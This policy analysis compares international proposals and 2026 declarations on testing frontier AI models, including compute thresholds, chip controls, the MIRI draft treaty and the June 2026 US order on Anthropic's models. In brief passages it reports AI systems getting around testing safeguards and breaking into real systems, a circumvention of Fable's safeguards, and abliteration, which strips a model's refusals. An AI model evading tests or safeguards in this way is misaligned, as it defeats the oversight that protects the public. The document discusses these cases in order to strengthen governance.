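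The compute part of the threshold would be between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, ten to a hundred times the EU's threshold. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would review it on a fixed schedule. Stauffacher argues that rules defined by capability "apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models", and that rivals can therefore negotiate over them.

He also expects most states to reject a binding core unless they get access to AI in return, and cites the nuclear treaty's Article IV as a promise that many developing countries consider broken. By access he means help with adapting open models to local languages and services, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. This is more realistic than promising every country a frontier developer. It also gives deploying states a reason to join, which an activity-based rule alone does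 not. But adapting open models can conflict with controlling dangerous ones, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The coalition would need to test a model before treating it as a public good.

The largest banks' extra duties come on top of minimum standards for all internationally active banks and principles for every national supervisor. Stauffacher misreads this part of the precedent when he writes that the world did not harmonise finance but "identified the systemic tier and governed just that". An AI agreement that followed the precedent would give every member some duties. Incident reporting and recognition of test results are the obvious candidates, but his plan leaves both voluntary. He also says more about which models belong in the core than about what should happen to them, and does not settle who would run the tests or who could stop a release.

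### Whether compute is still a good trigger

Stauffacher concedes that a fixed compute figure is "a weakening proxy for capability", because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of training. A smaller model can also learn from a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive models the bill covered, or more so.

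The case for keeping compute as a trigger for the duty is mostly practical. A regulator can know a model's training compute before the model exists, but can measure its capabilities only afterward. If the duty began only after someone had demonstrated a dangerous capability, the developer would already have the model and might have released it. Compute works well as a first filter, provided it is not the only one.

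The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold is covered, and the AI Office can add smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable. Stauffacher's version covers a model only if it both exceeds the compute threshold and shows capability well beyond the previous state of the art. That would exclude a dangerous model below the threshold, as well as a large model that merely caught up with its rivals. The EU's approach is safer for a testing condition because meeting either criterion is enough.

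Which developers a rule covers depends heavily on where its compute threshold is set. According to figures collected by CSIS, Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, but only three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), all of them American. The count probably misses newer models whose developers disclose too little for an estimate. On those figures, a rule that started at 10^26 would have applied to two companies, xAI and OpenAI, and to no Chinese developer, so it would be hard to present to the US Senate as neutral.

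Banks' scores are less likely to go out of date, because they measure each bank's share of a total that changes every year. A coalition could define frontier AI in a similar way, for instance as any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one appears, so a relative threshold would exempt some models that still need testing. The coalition would therefore also need a fixed capability test. The Basel Committee reviews its scoring method every three years, which would be far too slow for AI. A review every six months might be more suitable.

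### The same rule, but a burden on few states

A rule that is the same for every state can still burden some more than others. Only a handful of states would have developers to test, and all the negotiators would know which ones. A government that expects to bear nearly all the burden will treat a compute threshold much as it would treat a list of named states, except that it will bargain over where the threshold is set rather than over who is listed.

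The burden at least falls where the risk arises, and it moves when the risk moves. No state needs permission to become a developer home state, so the complaint India has made about the nuclear treaty since the 1960s would not apply. The countries with the largest banks also accepted rules that weigh mainly on their own companies, because they had just paid for a crisis, had helped write the rules, and wanted their competitors to face the same costs. The last motive could matter most for AI, since American developers would object less to a test that Chinese developers also had to take.

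Activity-based rules do little, however, for a state that lacks the means to carry out even its lighter duties. Regulators can give Germany and Malawi the same incident-reporting rule, but only Germany has an office ready to apply it. Giving some states more time and support therefore still makes sense alongside a common rule.

### Markets smaller than the EU

Few markets are large enough to impose duties on foreign AI developers as the EU has done. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a developer that left would give up a large share of its revenue. If Uruguay demanded its own test, a developer might stop serving Uruguay. Hacker and colleagues suggest that a state could keep some control over foreign models by requiring part of the AI supply chain to operate on its territory. This resembles requiring a foreign bank to open a local subsidiary, but a small market is rarely worth the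 cost of a separate data centre.

Small states can gain more leverage by acting together. If all members of a coalition refused untested models, a developer would risk losing the combined market, and it could satisfy every member with one test. The EU's evaluations could serve as that test if the Commission agreed to share the results, which may contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers. Small members would then depend on the Commission as well as the US government, though a seat in a supervisory college would at least let them question the evidence.

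Pooling works only if members keep to it. Each government would be tempted to admit a useful model early, especially if its own companies were falling behind competitors abroad. Countries that host foreign banks face a similar temptation when a large bank offers jobs and credit, but they can usually find another bank. A state that turned away the leading American models might be left with only Chinese models or open models several months behind. The threat to refuse entry is therefore most credible against a single new release, when an older model that has passed its tests is still available.

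## Draft AI agreements that divide states into classes

A coalition that refuses untested models pressures the companies that build them. It can also pressure governments by trading freely with states that accept its conditions and withholding AI chips or market access from the rest. Four proposals from 2023 to 2026 rely on this kind of pressure. Each separates members from non-members, and some also give a few members more power than the others.

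### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. A state would qualify by writing international standards into its law and showing that it could enforce them. The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves the penalties to its members. The American aviation regulator, for example, can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short.

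To qualify, a state might have to license three things (the figures are only examples):

- **Frontier models** trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The developer would describe the model, its training data and its hardware to the national regulator before training began. The developer or an outside evaluator would then assess the risks.
- **Companies** that train models above a set amount of compute. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules so far.
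- **Data centres** with more than 1,000 advanced chips. They could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers, and they would report customers who trained frontier models.

Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to adopt these trade restrictions in order to be certified. Normally a government must spend political capital to punish a state that breaks an agreement, so each government waits for another to act. If the penalty were already in every member's trade law, a government would have to spend political capital to avoid imposing it. The weakness is that if one or two large markets left, others could follow.

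A state would change class by passing or failing the organisation's assessment, regardless of its wealth or how many developers it had. Some evidence suggests that states respond to this sort of pressure. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose rules are weak. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though a country can comply and still have a lot of money laundering.

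A state without a developer would still need the same licensing laws as the United States. The organisation would monitor companies for any state that could not afford its own regulator, and the state would only have to impose the penalties. The organisation would also arrange for experts to visit, as several countries did for Kyrgyzstan after an aviation audit in 2016. This help would suit a small state that suddenly gained a developer.

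States with frontier AI developers and strong regulators would do their own monitoring. Trager and colleagues want this because international inspectors might otherwise learn how companies build the best models, and that knowledge could spread. The concern is reasonable, but under this arrangement international staff would look least closely at the most advanced companies. The leading AI states might also have reserved seats on the board, alongside other states and independent experts. No state would hold a reserved seat permanently, because the seats would go to whichever states led in AI at the time, just as the IAEA reserves board seats for the states that lead in nuclear technology.

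The plan puts little pressure on deploying states. In one version of the import rule, a company could sell its goods in certified states if it had developed them with AI trained in a certified state. A carmaker in an uncertified country could meet this rule by using an American model, so its government would have no reason to seek certification. A stricter version requires every jurisdiction in an AI product's supply chain to be certified. That would reach more states, but customs officers would have to trace software from supplier to supplier, which is much harder than tracing car parts.

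### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would start planning the organisation at a global summit and settle its structure within six months. Governments set up national testing institutes instead, and in 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to link them in a network. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, treats that network as the start of something larger. He wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025.

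He proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check that states and companies followed them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the non-proliferation treaty's export rule, would let only states that met the safeguards import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. These would grow out of national rules, under which developers notify their government before a frontier training run, protect the model's weights from theft, and submit the model to independent tests. All participating states would follow the safeguards and track their chips.

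The agreement could start with the states that control the chip supply: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. States that import chips would join by complying with the agreement, and those that did not comply would get no chips. There could also be a class between members and non-members. Engineers can make a chip unsuitable for a large training cluster by limiting how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Belfield suggests that members might sell these limited chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones.

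All this depends on knowing where the chips are. A registry of chip transfers would be the first step, and it could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chips made later could allow remote location checks, in which an inspector would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would mean the chip was at most 300 kilometres away. A longer delay than expected would suggest that somebody had moved it.

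A state that came into compliance could ask for a new assessment, but the other participating states would decide the result, so a political rival that met every safeguard might still have to wait. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China. He adds that China would be no worse off, since American export controls already deny it advanced chips and the agreement would at least offer a way to get them back.

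He also admits that critics may call the agreement unfair for the same reasons as the nuclear treaty, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent it. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because any state could adopt the safeguards, whereas no state can now meet the nuclear treaty's cut-off date. But the agreement would be unequal in its enforcement. The members could stop chip deliveries to Saudi Arabia within weeks if it broke the rules, but if the United States did, they would have to cut off the country that designs most of the chips. They would have some means of doing so, because American chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. However, as Belfield points out in another context, the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China.

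The same paper proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together. The United States would make most of the decisions, and its allies would hear about them or give advice. Allies might have to join the chips agreement to take part. A state could therefore accept every safeguard and get its chips but still have little say over the alliance's most powerful models.

### Equal limits, with two states in charge

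In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they have since revised. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely.

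The same training limits would apply to every party. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the same as the one Trager and colleagues had suggested two years earlier for requiring a licence. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

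Each party would also have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This number follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so:

*time to reach 10^22 FLOP = 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week*

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a training run that should have had approval, but a banned run would be impractical.

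These duties are equal on paper, though they would weigh most on the United States and China. Power over the treaty is far from equal. An Executive Council would run it, with the United States and China as its first members:

- Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run in the monitored range, in writing and on site. Either could refuse.
- Either country could veto the decisions of the technical staff.
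- The Council could amend the treaty for everyone. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.
- The technical staff would pass everything they learned to both countries. Other parties might receive a summary of a model's test results.
- An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the Council's unanimous approval.

An American company would thus need a Chinese inspector's signature, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's. A French company would need both, but France would have no say over American or Chinese companies. The rule on suspected sites is the hardest to defend, because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory and no other party could. Both countries would still have their spies and satellites, which the draft encourages them to use, while most smaller parties would have to trust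 the Council.

Scher and colleagues favor this arrangement because they think no agreement could work without the United States and China, and because a small Council could change the rules quickly as AI changed. In return, Council members would pay the regular budget. Other powerful states might negotiate a seat, but only if the existing members agreed. The Council would be more closed than the board that Trager and colleagues proposed, where seats would follow changes in the AI industry.

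States that stayed out would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could normally buy chips, but would need the Council's unanimous approval to buy the machines. The rule is stricter for machines because chips go out of date within a few years, whereas a state that built a chip factory could keep producing them after leaving the treaty. Outsiders could also face sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The draft would let any party take such action, though few have the means.

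None of the draft's fifteen articles explains how a state joins, although the aim is for nearly every state to join. In a post about states outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds some rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer states would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it already does for the nuclear treaty.

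The rules for leaving are much stricter than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines during that time. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from that treaty. The other members might be able to enforce the rule against a small hosting state, but it is hard to see how they would do so against the United States or China.

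Safety tests play only a small part in the draft. The technical staff could test any model trained with their approval, mainly to check whether the compute limits were still low enough, and could order a pause in training if they saw worrying capabilities. The treaty would reduce danger mainly by preventing large training runs, so it offers little guidance on testing the frontier models that companies are already building.

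### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, first proposed a domestic law written mainly with the United States in mind.

 

Independent evaluators would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei has a commercial interest in these questions. Anthropic would have to submit its models for testing, but the export controls he recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

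The last part of the essay extends these policies to a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making machines freely, defend one another, and exchange intelligence about people trying to misuse AI. They would also cooperate to keep chips from adversaries. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, so there would be no council or votes.

The essay contains no separate testing duties for members without frontier AI developers. These members would presumably adopt compatible standards, since Amodei describes the coalition as an international version of his domestic policies. But he recommends common standards because they would work better and burden companies less, and does not clearly make them a condition of entry. He is firmer that members "should have to" reject the use of AI for tyranny and must have safeguards for civil liberties. These requirements don't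 depend on testing, so Estonia could meet them without testing any models, and a repressive state would fail them even if it had an excellent testing institute.

The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit other countries that were ready to meet its standards. Amodei does not explain who would judge whether a country was ready. It is also unclear how the coalition would treat a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which is neither a democracy nor an adversary of the United States. In one passage the coalition denies the AI supply chain to all non-members, and in another it denies it only to adversaries.

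### Can a small group govern a global risk?

Ryan objects that the dangers would extend beyond the coalition's members. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, and the coalition would know little about what developers outside it were doing. He also doubts that other countries would accept its rules as legitimate. Developing countries appear in the essay only as recipients of AI's benefits, although many have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences and would suffer badly in an attack. He wants the states most exposed to these risks to help set the testing standards, and a body with broader membership than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

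The best reply is that a small group can start sooner and cooperate more closely. Trager and colleagues made this point in 2023, when they compared their global plan with a club of like-minded countries. Fewer governments would have to agree, and they would share more information and trust one another's judgement when they could not share it. This matters for testing because a full report on a biological weapons test might reveal which questions drew useful answers from the model. Britain might give that report to Japan, but neither would give it to Russia.

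One of Ryan's own examples supports the reply. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that work on verification should begin early. But the case also shows that one powerful government can stop a global negotiation. AI developers also would not wait ten years for such a negotiation to finish.

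Speed would not, however, enable a club without China to test Chinese models. Denying chips to outsiders might make matters worse because, as Belfield acknowledges, it encourages smuggling and gives them a reason to build their own supply chains. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a treaty can work even if some states stay out, but it assumes that both the United States and China join. Its argument therefore offers little support for a coalition that excludes China.

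How serious the legitimacy problem is depends on what the club does. If a few governments agree on testing methods and publish them, they impose nothing on anyone else. Ryan's objection is strong if the club withholds chips until other countries adopt rules those countries had no part in writing. Trager and colleagues note that a club and a global system can exist side by side, with basic standards for everyone and stricter ones among allies. A club could also promise states that join later a vote on the standards. The founders would give up some control, but the newcomers would have a better reason to comply.

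### What chip access can and cannot buy

All four proposals use chips as a reward or a sanction. Chips suit this use because few companies can supply them. Each of the sensitive items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on three companies or fewer. Withholding chips also has a lasting effect, because a state that stops receiving new ones falls behind within a few years, while a state that has learned to enrich uranium keeps that knowledge.

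But the pressure varies across the three kinds of state. It is strongest on hosting states, whose data centres need regular chip deliveries, so chip access is a good way to persuade them to accept inspections. It is weak against the largest developer home states. The United States could hardly lose access to chips, and China makes some of its own. Most deploying states buy few advanced chips, because their companies rent computing power or use finished models over the internet. Even under the MIRI draft, outsiders could rent monitored chips in member states.

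Chips may also matter less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and a state would need far fewer chips. Their draft therefore also bans some AI research, a ban that would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

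### Where the four proposals treat states differently

None of the four proposals gives members without developers lighter testing duties. The proposals mainly treat members differently from outsiders on access, and differently from each other on decision-making.

| Proposal | Members' testing duties | Access | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | The same standards for all, with monitoring as a service for states that need it | Trade in AI, and possibly chips, depends on certification | Possible board seats for the leading AI states, among others |
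| Secure Chips Agreement | The same safeguards for all | Advanced chips only for compliant states | Participating states reassess those that come into compliance |
| MIRI draft treaty | The same limits for all, with tests of approved models | No chips for outsiders; members need approval for chip-making machines | The United States and China run the Council |
| Coalition of democracies | Coordinated standards, with no separate duties | Chips shared inside and denied outside | Each state keeps its own authority |

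The International AI Organization comes closest to setting different testing duties for different states, because it would offer some states help in meeting the common standard. The help would not change the duties themselves, so a state with no AI developers would still have to pass licensing laws for developers.

Unequal votes could also weaken a coalition's safety tests, because the states with the most votes would probably be those whose companies had to take the tests, and they would have an interest in keeping them easy. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would at least check each other, but a coalition in which only one state had large AI developers would lack that check. Such a coalition could still reserve a seat for that state when setting testing standards, provided the state could not veto tests of its own companies' models.

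## The 2026 declarations on frontier AI and who signed them

Researchers, campaigners and the head of an AI company wrote these four proposals, and no government has adopted any of them. Governments' own agreements are much looser. In the autumn of 2026 two groups of leaders signed declarations on frontier AI. Britain then said it would seek a further agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China.

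### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first declaration on September 21, 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN's annual meetings. The Dutch government published it the next day. The full text, in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on one page. It begins with recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. Three requests follow:

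- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
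- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. A developer can require testing in its own procedures, but only a government can compel testing by a developer that would rather skip it, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law that would do so. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that they had urged binding safety measures. That fairly describes their aim, but the leaders did not specify which governments would impose the measures.

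For the eight EU countries on the list, the AI Act already covers part of the first request, though not the independent evaluators.

The Call's only support for poorer states is the promise of access to trusted evaluation. Developing countries have asked for similar support at the UN, and the Montreal Protocol shows one way to fund it. But the Call creates no fund, and it gives all governments the same responsibility for providing access, so on paper Moldova is as responsible as Germany for making sure that Kenya can get a model tested.

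On the day of the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Leaders of other countries can still sign.

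### The Paris Declaration

Britain, France and Japan did sign the second declaration, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9. The French presidency published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text with its signatories as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments signed, along with nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

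The table uses the lists from September 21 for the Call and November 10 for the Paris Declaration.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call for Control | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
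| Only the Paris Declaration | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |

Early reports of the Paris list varied. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, but only six countries, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The list has since grown, and by November 30 Macron was speaking of about 20 countries, according to Sina Finance (2026).

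The signatories made three main commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. It would focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The second is to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and the third is to set up a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. The last two would help a government that cannot run its own tests, though the findings it most needs from a biological weapons test would probably be too sensitive to publish.

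The second commitment is to hold everyone in the AI industry responsible "based on their role in this ecosystem". Policymakers recognise the need for laws assigning responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and any known limitations and risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, and to have a way of shutting down the models they control, even during training or internal use.

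The third commitment covers early warnings about serious incidents among companies, among governments, and between companies and governments. Policymakers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories were more cautious about the reporting system, agreeing only that it would be valuable to strengthen existing arrangements and explore whether a new mechanism would help.

The Paris Declaration covers what happens inside AI companies more fully than the September Call does. It refers to the Call in its introduction but does not repeat the demand for mandatory tests before release or the idea of an international institution. This may be because developers and three more governments with AI companies had to agree to the wording, but it is hard to be sure from only two texts with different hosts.

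CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The signatories would use common methods to measure a model's dangers but would not have agreed on what level of danger is unacceptable.

### American companies without their government

Four of the nine companies, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, are based in the United States. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, but neither country's government was on the November 10 list. Only Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia signed alongside their home governments.

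The declaration's signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. For a model that OpenAI trains in Texas, the obvious authority is American. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, so OpenAI could comply strictly and still refuse a test. European rules apply to models on the EU market with or without the declaration. Leaving standards to national authorities also allows a developer's home state to set weak ones, just as countries can choose weak targets under the Paris climate agreement.

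The promise to support outside evaluation may not change much for the largest American signatories. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI already have testing agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the wording on existing arrangements lets them continue as before. The US government could also stop them from giving testers in Norway or Canada access to a model, as its June order on two Anthropic models showed.

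The shutdown promise goes beyond the newer American state bills and covers models that a developer uses only internally. But it covers only models within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of published weights. Developers merely "acknowledge" the danger of removing safeguards, such as by abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

In Britain, by contrast, the government signed but Google DeepMind's parent company did not. Meta and China did not sign either. A coalition could therefore include only the state or only the company. Having only the state is more useful for testing, because a government can compel a company on its territory, whereas OpenAI cannot commit the US government to anything.

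Company signatures still have some value because they give the other signatories a public promise to quote if Anthropic or OpenAI turns outside evaluators away. The promise is also easier to get than a treaty, though easier to abandon because the declaration has no procedure for checking whether anyone has kept it.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI, although Britain had not signed the Call. After signing in Paris, his government issued a joint statement with Norway on November 12, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security and international governance among other subjects. On November 30 he set out his own plan to a parliamentary committee. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the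 sand* (2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public know about the risks, because developers are open about them and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

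These are outcomes rather than duties. The third comes closest to a testing condition, but Burnham has not said which government must let the experts in, or what happens if they find a problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, may soon supply some of the detail, as it is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

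Burnham also offered to open the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. This is the most concrete response so far to the September request for trusted evaluation in every region. Kenya's government, for example, could ask experienced testers to explain a result, or perhaps to examine a model on its behalf, without first building its own institute. The announcement leaves the terms open, including who would pay and which countries would come first. The institute has also offered to help companies with independent evaluation, so other governments would compete with them for its staff. The British budget set aside another £500 million, but this has to cover frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

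A country that relied on this offer would depend on Britain's judgement and access. The institute can share only what it learns, and the developers and the US government have a lot of influence over that. Other countries might also be wary of Britain's opinion of Google DeepMind's models, because the company is based in Britain. They could trust that opinion more easily if the institute published its methods.

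The G20 gives the Compact a chance that the two declarations lacked, because the United States and China are both members. At least eight of the G20's nineteen member countries have signed one of the autumn texts: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken or block the Compact. Donald Trump may be hard to persuade, since he promoted "super intelligence" at the UN in September while other leaders asked for safeguards (Euronews, *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

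### Different roles for companies, the same duties for states

All three texts can be set against the five duties that a testing condition might contain.

| Duty | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers submit to tests | A request to companies | Developers support outside evaluation where appropriate | Independent experts can check developers |
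| Run or supervise tests | Access to trusted evaluation in all regions | Common methods and oversight by national authorities | No duty, but Britain offers its institute's help |
| Act when a model fails | A possible institution would call states together | Developers can shut down models they control | People can step in |
| Recognise others' results | Common standards only | Results become easier to compare | Nothing yet |
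| Report incidents | Governments share reports | Companies and governments share warnings | Developers report quickly |

No text in the table gives two groups of states different duties. There is no Annex I and no class of recognised AI powers. The texts assign work by role, mostly to companies and to governments in general. France, which has the leading European developer, accepted the same commitments in Paris as Sierra Leone, which has no developer.

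Dividing duties by role is much like an activity-based rule. If a frontier developer opened in Sierra Leone, it could sign the developers' commitments, and the government would not need a new status.

However, the Paris Declaration applies the principle only partly. It groups developers' home states, hosting states and deploying states together as "policy makers", and it sets no separate duties for companies that run data centres or deploy other companies' models. The principle is a good basis for a testing condition, but a coalition would have to work out what it means for each kind of state.

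Neither the Call nor the Paris text is binding. The Call is an appeal. The Paris signatories used the word "commit", but they set no deadlines or penalties and did not provide for ratification. A government can join either one by signing, without first passing a law or letting anyone inspect a data centre. The Manchester Compact does not exist yet. The two existing texts are therefore evidence of what governments are willing to endorse when little is required of them, and weaker evidence of what they would accept as conditions of membership.

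### Asking for duties that fall mainly on others

The September list contains very few developers that such tests would affect. Iceland, Latvia and Moldova, for example, have no frontier developer. Their leaders are asking for mandatory tests that American and Chinese companies would have to carry out.

Støre has defended this by saying that the public is at risk. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was responding to warnings from inside the AI industry, including one from an Anthropic researcher. In the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control.

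The argument holds wherever a company has its office. An AI-assisted attack can hit a hospital in Reykjavik as easily as one in San Francisco, and Icelanders have no vote on American regulation. States downwind of a polluting factory can reasonably ask for filters even if they have no factories. Burnham said that a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had probably involved AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. If he is right, countries that use digital public services already suffer some of the harm from models developed elsewhere.

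A sceptic could still argue that signing demands little of a government. Latvia will lose no AI company by calling for tests, and its leaders get credit at home for taking the danger seriously. Governments may also change their minds once they have a developer to protect. The United Arab Emirates, Canada and Germany may be among the first to face this pressure, since all three signed the Call while trying to build powerful AI companies of their own.

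Those three signatures weaken the sceptic's case somewhat, because the governments endorsed rules that could later apply to their own companies. The European Commission's signature is also more than symbolic, since it already enforces evaluation duties and so risks losing early access to new models. Most of the other signatories have a good claim to be heard because they bear the risk, but bearing it does not show that they would give anything up to reduce it.

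The declaration that Kenya, Ireland and Norway signed leaves out measures that are already in their power. Kenya cannot order OpenAI to have its models tested, but it could keep untested models out of its ministries. Ireland could let inspectors into data centres that run frontier models, and Norway could help pay for the evaluations that the Call proposes for every region.

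## Testing duties for states that only host or deploy frontier AI

A coalition could require members without frontier AI developers to use powers they already have, such as control over data centres and public purchasing. But these states depend on decisions made elsewhere, as many of them found in June 2026.

### The June 2026 access order

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said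 the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government then let Anthropic release Mythos on June 26 to a group of "trusted" companies and agencies, all of them American. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign partners could use Mythos. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it within days.

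Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that some allied governments had already been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". A week before the order, President Trump had signed a directive that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces rely on. Just Security pointed out that his government then made Anthropic disable a system that America's allies relied on.

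The order applied to British users too, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. A state could therefore meet every testing condition and still lose both the model and the ability to examine it.

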